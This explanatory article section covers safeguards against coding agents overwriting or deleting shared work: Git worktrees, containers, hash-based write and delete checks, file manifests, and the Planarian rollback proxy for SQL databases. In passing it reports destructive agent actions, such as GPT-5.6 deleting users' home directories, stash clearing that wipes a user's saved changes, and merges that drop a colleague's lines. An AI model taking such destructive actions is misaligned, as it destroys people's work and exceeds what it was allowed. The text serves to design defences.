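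OpenAI suggests "Overwrite" when the two copies conflict, such as when the destination still contains changes from testing an earlier worktree. That is good advice for leftover test changes, but a conflict can also mean that a colleague has edited the same lines. Even when "Apply" finds no conflict, the combined program can be wrong, for example if one person's correction depends on a change that the agent later removed.

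Separate worktrees are also not fully isolated from each other. They share one history and, according to Git's worktree manual, nearly all references whose names begin with `refs/`. Those include branches and the stash, so an agent that runs `git stash clear` in its own worktree deletes changes that the user set aside in another. The app's sync also doesn't copy back files that Git ignores, such as local settings.

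A worktree doesn't restrict which folders the agent can reach, so it would not have prevented GPT-5.6 from deleting users' home directories. A container gives the agent its own file system and processes, so a mistaken `rm -rf "$HOME"` deletes the container's home directory instead of the user's, unless the user has mounted the real one there.

Neither arrangement covers anything outside the copy. Two agents in separate containers can still delete each other's rows if both run their tests on the same database. They can also interfere with each other's work through a shared e-mail account, cloud account or running service. For projects that don't use Git, the Codex app's automations run directly in the project folder.

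### Checks before writing or deleting

Where people and agents do share files, software can refuse to overwrite a file that has changed since the agent last saw it. The program around the model calculates a hash, a short fingerprint of a file's contents, whenever the agent reads or writes the file. Before the next write, it compares the stored hash with a new one:

write to f only if h(f now) = h(f when the agent last saw it)

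If a colleague has added a line since the agent read the file, the hashes differ, so the write fails and the agent has to read the file again. This prevents the agent from erasing the line with an outdated copy. It doesn't prevent the agent from deleting the line deliberately, because its next write after rereading the file will pass the check.

Copilot's later undo, Aider's undo command and `git reset --keep` all apply a check of this kind. Claude Code also has a milder measure. Anthropic says the model receives a note when a file it read earlier changes on disk. The model still has to act on that note, and a mere reminder to check did little good in the clinic task that Kadu and colleagues tested.

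For deletions, the program also needs a manifest, a list of the files that the agent created. If M is the manifest, the rule becomes:

delete f only if f ∈ M and h(f now) = h(f when the agent last wrote it)

The forty-file folder ends up with five untracked files: the agent's four scratch files and the colleague's new one. `git clean -f` would delete all five. The program deletes only the four listed in the manifest, so the colleague's file stays. If the colleague had typed notes into one of the scratch files, its hash would no longer match, and the program would leave that file too and report it.

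The manifest works better if the software writes it rather than the model, because the model may omit a file after a long conversation is shortened. But the software can only list what it observes. A program that records only edits made with its own tools will miss files that a script creates, and one that compares the folder before and after each command may list a colleague's file as the agent's.

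With either check, a colleague could still save a file in the instant between the comparison and the write, unless the program can lock the file. Neither check can detect that a colleague has started using a scratch file without editing it.

### Undoing changes in other systems

File snapshots can't reverse a change to a remote database. *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to solve this by saving and restoring an agent's files, its running programs and its changes to outside services together. In one example, an agent corrects database records and writes a local report about the corrections. If the user undoes only the local changes, the report disappears but the corrections stay.

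Planarian runs the agent's commands in a container and saves its files and the memory of its programs, storing only what has changed since the last save. For outside services, it places a proxy, an intermediary program, between the agent and the service. The prototype supports databases that use the query language SQL. When the agent sends a command that changes data, the proxy turns it into three steps:

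1. Save the current values of the rows that the command will affect.
2. Run the agent's command.
3. Record the keys, or identifiers, of the rows that it affected.

The database carries out all three as one transaction, so either all of them take effect or none does. To roll back, Planarian goes through the agent's commands in reverse order. It restores the saved values of rows the agent changed or deleted, and deletes rows the agent added. The proxy rejects any command it couldn't undo. The agent keeps its memory of the failed attempt and receives a description of the restored state, so it can avoid repeating the mistake.

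This adds little time. Guo and colleagues recorded agents' actions and replayed them with and without Planarian. Saving the state after every action added 1% to the completion time of nine system-administration tasks and less than 3% to that of 16 software-building tasks. A comparison system that saved everything in full each time added 20% and 59%. Planarian added 3% on 50 database tasks, where it restored both the container and the database.

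However, Guo and colleagues guarantee consistency only on the assumption that nobody else affects the part of the outside service that the agent can read and change. Many company databases don't meet that condition. The paper doesn't test what happens in those cases, but the procedure implies an answer.

Suppose a product costs €25, the agent changes the price to €30, and a colleague then changes it to €32. A rollback restores the saved €25 and overwrites the colleague's price. If the agent added a customer and a colleague has since added their phone number, the rollback deletes the whole record. Changes to rows the agent never touched are safe. Planarian is therefore more selective than restoring a snapshot of the whole database, but it still returns each row the agent changed to its old state. In the price example, `git revert` would have stopped at the €32 and reported a conflict.

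A freshness check could prevent this. Before writing €25 back, the proxy could confirm that the row still contains €30, and ask the user if it doesn't. But as the paper describes it, the third step records only the keys of the affected rows, so the proxy would also have to save the values the agent wrote.

Guo and colleagues mention the databases Neon and Dolt, which can create separate branches of their data, as Git does with code. An agent could work in its own branch, but somebody would have to merge it afterwards.

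### Does isolation make the wording unimportant?

For code under Git, there is a strong case that version control and separate workspaces can nearly do the job. An agent told to "restore the original state" of a private copy can't undo a colleague's changes, because they aren't there. This holds whether the agent reads the instruction as a target or as a limit on its own changes, and even if it forgets which files it made. A team that can give its agent a separate worktree or container therefore has better reason to rely on that than on instructions in a prompt.

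Separate workspaces offer less protection at the merge, which teams may also leave to the agent. An agent told to "resolve the conflicts and leave the branch clean" can resolve every conflict by keeping its own version. The new commit then drops the colleague's conflicting lines, though Git will still have them if the colleague committed them.

Other tasks can't take place in a private copy, because their purpose is to change something shared. An agent that reserves a meeting room has to do so in the calendar everyone uses. The same goes for replying to a customer, closing a ticket or changing the settings of a running server. Some of these systems may be able to check whether an entry has changed before the agent writes to it, but an agent asked to "put the calendar back as it was" still has to work out whose appointments that includes.

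People may also want to work in the same files as an agent, as the simulated users in SWE-Touch did when they edited code during a repair. A separate worktree would keep the agent from undoing such an edit, but it would also keep the agent from seeing it until the merge. A user who wants to correct an agent by editing its code therefore has to share a worktree with it and rely on it to tell the user's changes from its own.
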